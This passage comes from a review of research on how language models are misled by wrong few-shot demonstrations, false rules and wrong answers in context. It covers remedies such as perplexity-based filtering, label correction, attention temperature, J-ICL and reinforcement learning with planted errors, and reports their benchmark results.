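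However, models sometimes copy an example's approach while correcting its errors. In another of Nam and colleagues' tests, the prompt contained an unusual solution to a programming problem that used recursion (a function that calls itself). The solution was meant to be correct, but as printed in the paper, it calls a function that it never defines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 both switched to recursion after seeing it, but the solutions shown for them fix the faulty call and add a way to avoid repeated work.

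### Reasoning settings

Whether a model reasons before it answers could strongly affect its results in all of these tests. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides the clearest evidence. In its tests of long tasks with many turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors planted in the model's earlier answers rose, even in large models. With thinking mode switched on, Qwen3 models no longer showed this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

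That result doesn't hold for every kind of false context. Each turn in the long tasks was a new step, so the earlier mistakes didn't supply an answer to the current one. In Nam and colleagues' geometry test, the prompt did supply an answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 24 to 27 points even though it is a reasoning model. They limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens, which is tight for difficult problems, so it might have done better with more. The models in *From Harm to Help* all reasoned at length, and the demonstrations made their reasoning worse.

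Li and colleagues don't report what reasoning settings they used for the six leading models on FakeContext-Bench. A model that answers immediately has to choose between the pattern and its knowledge, while one that reasons first can work out both answers and then infer which one the user wants. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash could therefore come partly from different settings, so the ranking isn't a reliable guide to how the models compare when all of them reason first. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily raise the scores, because a model that considers the force example carefully might still conclude that the user wants the invented law applied, and answer 24.

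## Ways to reduce the damage and what they cost

Anything that makes a model rely less on wrong demonstrations may also make it rely less on correct ones, so a remedy has to be tested with both. Remedies can change which demonstrations go into the prompt, how the prompt presents them, how the model processes them, or how developers train the model.

### Removing or correcting suspect demonstrations

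Checking labels by hand can keep wrong demonstrations out of the prompt, but checking only a few achieves little. When 30% of the stored examples had wrong labels from similar classes, Bodner found that checking a random tenth of the store recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 points lost. Checking the tenth that was retrieved most often recovered 1.0. Bodner recommends deleting a doubtful example instead of keeping its label, because a missing example does less harm than a wrong one. Someone has to judge which examples are doubtful, though, and automatically dropping those whose labels disagreed with the model's own answers didn't help.

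Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, look for suspect examples using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

```
perplexity  =  exp( − average log probability of the tokens )
```

A question followed by a wrong answer tends to have higher perplexity than the same question with the right answer. But the difference is small, and a hard question with a right answer can have higher perplexity than an easy one with a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues therefore compare each example only with similar ones:

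1. Choose demonstrations in the usual way, for instance the ones most similar to the query.
2. For each one, find its four nearest neighbours in the store.
3. Rank these five examples by perplexity.
4. If the chosen example is in the worse half, replace it with its nearest neighbour from the better half.

They tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on six datasets that require written answers, such as science questions and shell commands. They replaced some stored answers with answers from unrelated tasks, and others with plausible but wrong answers from GPT-4. The table gives average scores over the six datasets when the demonstrations were the examples most similar to the query.

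| Wrong answers in the store | Without ranking | With ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| 20% unrelated | 33.8 | 40.1 |
| 60% unrelated | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 20% plausible | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| 60% plausible | 30.1 | 34.2 |

Ranking recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy when a fifth of the answers were unrelated to their questions, but only a third when 60% were wrong but plausible. Plausible errors are harder to find because the model assigns them higher probability. When all the stored examples were correct, ranking lowered accuracy by only about half a point. This happened because the method still replaces many examples, usually with ones less similar to the query.

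The method assumes that most of an example's neighbours are correct. On the four datasets that Gao and colleagues tested, the gain shrank from about ten points to one as the share of unrelated answers rose from 60% to 90%. If a programmer has swapped the codes for two classes, the neighbours are all wrong in the same way, and each replacement is as bad as the original. Comparing the labels with the model's prior would expose such a swap, but it would also flag deliberate relabelling.

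*From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that performance held up fairly well when less than about 40% of the demonstrations were wrong, but fell quickly above that level. Filters that rely on a correct majority therefore work best where performance already holds up fairly well without them.

Other methods use an outside source of trusted labels. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a small model on a clean tenth of each dataset to read ten demonstrations together and correct their labels. On a paraphrase task, making half of the labels wrong lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo from 78.4% to 51.5%. Correcting the labels brought it back to 76.2%, and the corrections did not reduce accuracy when the labels were already right. On hate speech, with a different retrieval method, the corrections lowered accuracy by 1.5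 points when the labels were clean and raised it by almost 14 points when half were wrong.

When half the labels in a two-class task are wrong, the corrections must come mostly from what the small model learned from its clean examples, of which there are about 370 in the paraphrase task. Using only those clean examples as demonstrations would be simpler, but Kang and colleagues don't include this option in their comparison.

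*Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) also uses outside labels. It estimates how each stored example affects the model's error on separate validation examples, and removes the stored examples that seem to increase that error before retrieval. This could in principle expose a mistake that all the demonstrations share, if the validation labels don't contain the same mistake.

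### Changing how the prompt presents examples

Some simple changes need no new labels. Calibration removes a model's constant preference for one label, the channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels, and one correct example placed last can counteract the effect of a run of identical labels.

Moving the examples out of the descriptions of the answer options and into a separate block can also reduce the damage. Bodner tested both placements with the same examples on Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe. When all the wrong labels named a single rival class instead of several, accuracy fell by an extra 13.2 points with the examples in the descriptions, but only 6.8 with them in a block. Correct examples helped Jev about equally in both places. Three of six other classifiers showed the same pattern and two showed the opposite, so users would have to test this on their own model.

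A prompt can also include a wrong example and label it as wrong. Contrastive chain-of-thought prompting does this by putting a faulty worked solution beside a correct one and telling the model to avoid the mistakes. Labeling the example could in principle show the model what to avoid, instead of giving it a bad pattern to follow.

In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of prompt with others, using GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every prompt with examples had two.

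| Dataset | No examples | Two similar correct | One correct, one marked wrong | Liang and colleagues' selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 85.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 87.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.3% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| SingleEq (equations) | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 94.8% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 77.6% | 83.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% | 75.2% |
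| StrategyQA (facts) | 66.1% | 63.1% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| Last letters of words | 41.8% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 76.5% |

Replacing a correct example with one marked as wrong lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points on four datasets and never raised it. These results don't show that marking is useless, because the prompt also lost a correct example and the experiment didn't test the same mistake unmarked. But they give no reason to add wrong examples deliberately when correct ones are available.

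Kang and colleagues tested marking more directly by keeping the labels the same and adding only a mark. A small classifier rated its confidence in each label, and the prompt showed "high" or "low" beside it. With half of the labels wrong, GPT-Neo's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.3% on paraphrases and from 31.8% to 35.9% on film reviews with five classes, but fell from 47.4% to 46.8% on hate speech. With correct labels, the marks changed accuracy by less than two points. Marking can help, though much less than correcting the labels did on the paraphrase task. Marking also doesn't reliably stop models from copying errors. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models still made similar errors after being told that an earlier attempt was wrong.

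The selection method in the last column of the table uses wrong answers to choose examples but doesn't show them to the model. Liang and colleagues first had the model attempt half of each dataset and recorded its failures. For each new question, they found a similar one that the model had failed. They then showed the model two correctly solved examples, one similar to the failed question and one similar to the new question. This beat showing two correct examples similar to the new question on six of the seven datasets. But except on the last-letter task, it gained at most about two points over using no examples.

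### Adjusting attention

Early exit and switching off a few attention heads both recovered some of the accuracy that GPT-J lost to false labels, although similar heads also help models learn legitimate new rules. A gentler change is to make attention less selective. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, study the number τ in the attention step:

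```
attention weights  =  softmax( match scores / τ )
```

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If three demonstrations have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they get 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention when τ is 1, but 51%, 31% and 19% when τ is 2. A wrong label on the best match then has less influence. (This is not the temperature setting that users adjust to make a model's text more or less random.)

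Demir and Doğan worked out the best temperature for a simplified transformer on tasks where each answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The prediction error has the form A/τ² − B/τ + C, which is lowest at τ = 2A/B. In a simple case, this becomes approximately:

```
best τ  =  v + ( σ²/b + v × d ) / n
```

In a task where each input has 50 values and the inputs and the task's weights both have a variance of 1, raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 25 raises the best temperature from 1.50 to 1.75 with 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, the same change raises it only from 1.05 to about 1.08, because random errors already largely cancel out over so many examples.

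Demir and Doğan then tested Llama-2-7B on science questions, with plausible wrong answers made using Gao and colleagues' method. Adjusting the temperature in every layer improved scores for several numbers of examples and shares of wrong answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers. They call their rule for choosing the temperature in such models preliminary, and the evidence is thin because it comes from one older model on one dataset.

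In the theory, the noise is random, so errors in different examples tend to cancel when attention spreads over more of them. The adjustment probably wouldn't help if all the demonstrations followed the same false rule, because their errors wouldn't cancel. Too high a temperature also makes correct examples less useful, because the model pays less attention to the most relevant one. To use the adjustment, users would need an estimate of how many labels are wrong and access to the model's internals.

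### Training that makes models follow demonstrations

Two established methods train models to learn better from few-shot examples. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks in the few-shot format, so that it learns to infer each task from the examples. Symbol tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to rely on how the inputs map to the labels. Both methods rest on the assumption that the examples are a reliable guide to the query.

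Li and colleagues applied both methods to four base models and tested the results on FakeContext-Bench, their benchmark of false rules. They also tested their own method, J-ICL. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on ICLEval, a test of copying and of learning valid rules from examples. The second is the share of all FakeContext-Bench responses that gave the real answer.

| Model | Base | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
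|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2% / 20.6% | 72.6% / 20.3% | 68.7% / 21.9% | 73.1% / 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7% / 23.1% | 75.9% / 21.3% | 74.9% / 8.1% | 76.0% / 28.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% / 19.3% | 74.0% / 19.5% | 77.2% / 6.9% | 78.4% / 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% / 17.7% | 68.0% / 3.1% | 64.7% / 17.5% | 69.3% / 33.4% |

Symbol tuning lowered the share of real answers by 14.95 points for Qwen3-8B, the largest drop, and by 12.4 points for Qwen3-14B. MetaICL lowered it by 14.5 points for Llama. In the other five cases the share changed by less than two points, so these methods can do serious harm but don't always.

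MetaICL had the smallest losses of any model in Min and colleagues' random-label tests. That result is consistent with its effect on Llama here, because random labels contain no rule for a model to follow, while false examples that all agree form the kind of pattern MetaICL trains a model to find.

### Training on rules that apply and rules that don't

J-ICL, short for Jurisdiction In-Context Learning, adds training prompts whose demonstrations follow a rule that doesn't apply to the query. In one case, the task is to count how often a letter occurs in a sentence:

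| | Statement in the prompt | Answers in the demonstrations | Answer to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | Use ordinary letter counting | 4, 4, 1 | 6 |
| The rule doesn't apply | A private proposal adds 1 to each count, but ordinary counting is still standard | 5, 5, 2 | 6 |

The right answer is 6 in both cases, so a model that always copied the demonstrated rule would get the second one wrong. Ignoring the examples could get both right, but the model would then do badly on the ordinary few-shot prompts also used in training. To do well on all the training prompts, it has to judge whether the demonstrated rule applies. Training rewards only the final answer and provides no label for whether the rule applies.

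Training starts with 60% of the objective's weight on ordinary few-shot prompts, 5% on pairs like the one above, and 35% on pairs in which the rule never applies but the false rule, the examples or the wording changes.

On average, J-ICL raised ICLEval accuracy by 5.84 points over the base models and the share of real answers by 9.20 points. The gain in real answers varied widely between models. It was 15.7 points for Llama but only 2.3 for Qwen3-4B, which also gave the false rule's answer more often (60.5% of the time, up from 53.9%). Qwen3-4B gave fewer unrelated answers but was no better at choosing the real answer over the false one. Even Llama still gave the false rule's answer more often (43.7%) than the real one (33.4%).

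The prompts with inapplicable rules are essential. Without them, Qwen3-8B's Reality Rate, which excludes unrelated answers, was 17.25%, compared with 33.95% for full J-ICL and 27.51% for the base model. Training only on rules that apply therefore made the model easier to mislead than no extra training did. Matching the prompts in pairs mattered less. Mixing the same prompts without pairing them lowered the Reality Rate by 1.3 points, which could be chance, and ICLEval accuracy by 4.1 points.

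J-ICL's good results on both tests also depend on its settings. For Qwen3-4B, increasing the share of training units with inapplicable rules from 40% to 60% raised the Reality Rate from 27.43% to 34.71%, but lowered ICLEval accuracy from 73.14% to 62.89%, below the base model's 67.21%. Doubling the learning rate had a similar effect. None of the settings Li and colleagues report for this model substantially improved both scores.

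It is unclear how far J-ICL generalises. Li and colleagues kept the benchmark's theories and prompts out of training, but the training data included confidently stated personal theories, and the benchmark introduces its false rules in the same way. When they reworded the benchmark's statements about where a theory applies, J-ICL's advantage on Qwen3-8B ranged from 3.2 to 7.2 points and was smallest for the version that shared the fewest words with the original.

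In another check, the prompt stated that the rule applied. Describing the rule as private instead of official then left 96.77% of the answers unchanged, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned to reject anything called "private".

Li and colleagues measured resistance to false rules only on their own benchmark. They didn't test flipped labels, scattered labelling errors or faulty worked solutions. J-ICL trains models to use statements about whether a rule applies. A prompt with accidentally mislabelled reviews usually contains no such statement, so without a test there is little reason to expect a large improvement on those prompts.

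### Training with wrong answers in the context

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer correctly even when the prompt contains a wrong answer to the question being asked. They presented the wrong answer either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply and, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers, rewarded the model only for answering correctly.

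They trained three models with two to four billion parameters on two sets of questions, one about science and one about people's thoughts and intentions. They then tested the models on those two sets and four others. They report relative gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 43% when the prompt contained the assistant's earlier mistakes and 60% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Adding errors to another method, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, gave gains of 34% and 35%.

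The results in the table are in percentage points, averaged equally over the three models and the two groups of tests. With this averaging, the relative gain for earlier mistakes is 38%, slightly below the reported figure.

| Wrong answer in the prompt | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's earlier mistakes | 37.5% | 40.9% | 56.4% |
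| User's suggestion | 33.1% | 32.6% | 52.2% |

Much of the improvement comes from the social tests. On one of these, after ordinary training, the two weaker models scored below 1% when a user had suggested a wrong answer, and one of them scored above 30% after earlier mistakes. Training with errors raised all of these scores. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained 18 to 21 points on the social tests but nothing on the logical ones.

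A model trained this way might also learn a shortcut. If the answer in the context is always wrong, the model can rule it out without solving the question, which raises its chance of guessing correctly among four options from 25% to 33%. The main tests contain only wrong answers, so they don't measure whether the models would also reject a correct one. They also don't include solved examples of other questions. Noticing that several such examples share a false rule is a different skill from ignoring a wrong answer to the current question.

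The trained models also didn't necessarily get better at correcting themselves over several real attempts. Nam and colleagues explain that the training helps a model recover the ability it would have without the misleading context, but doesn't teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.
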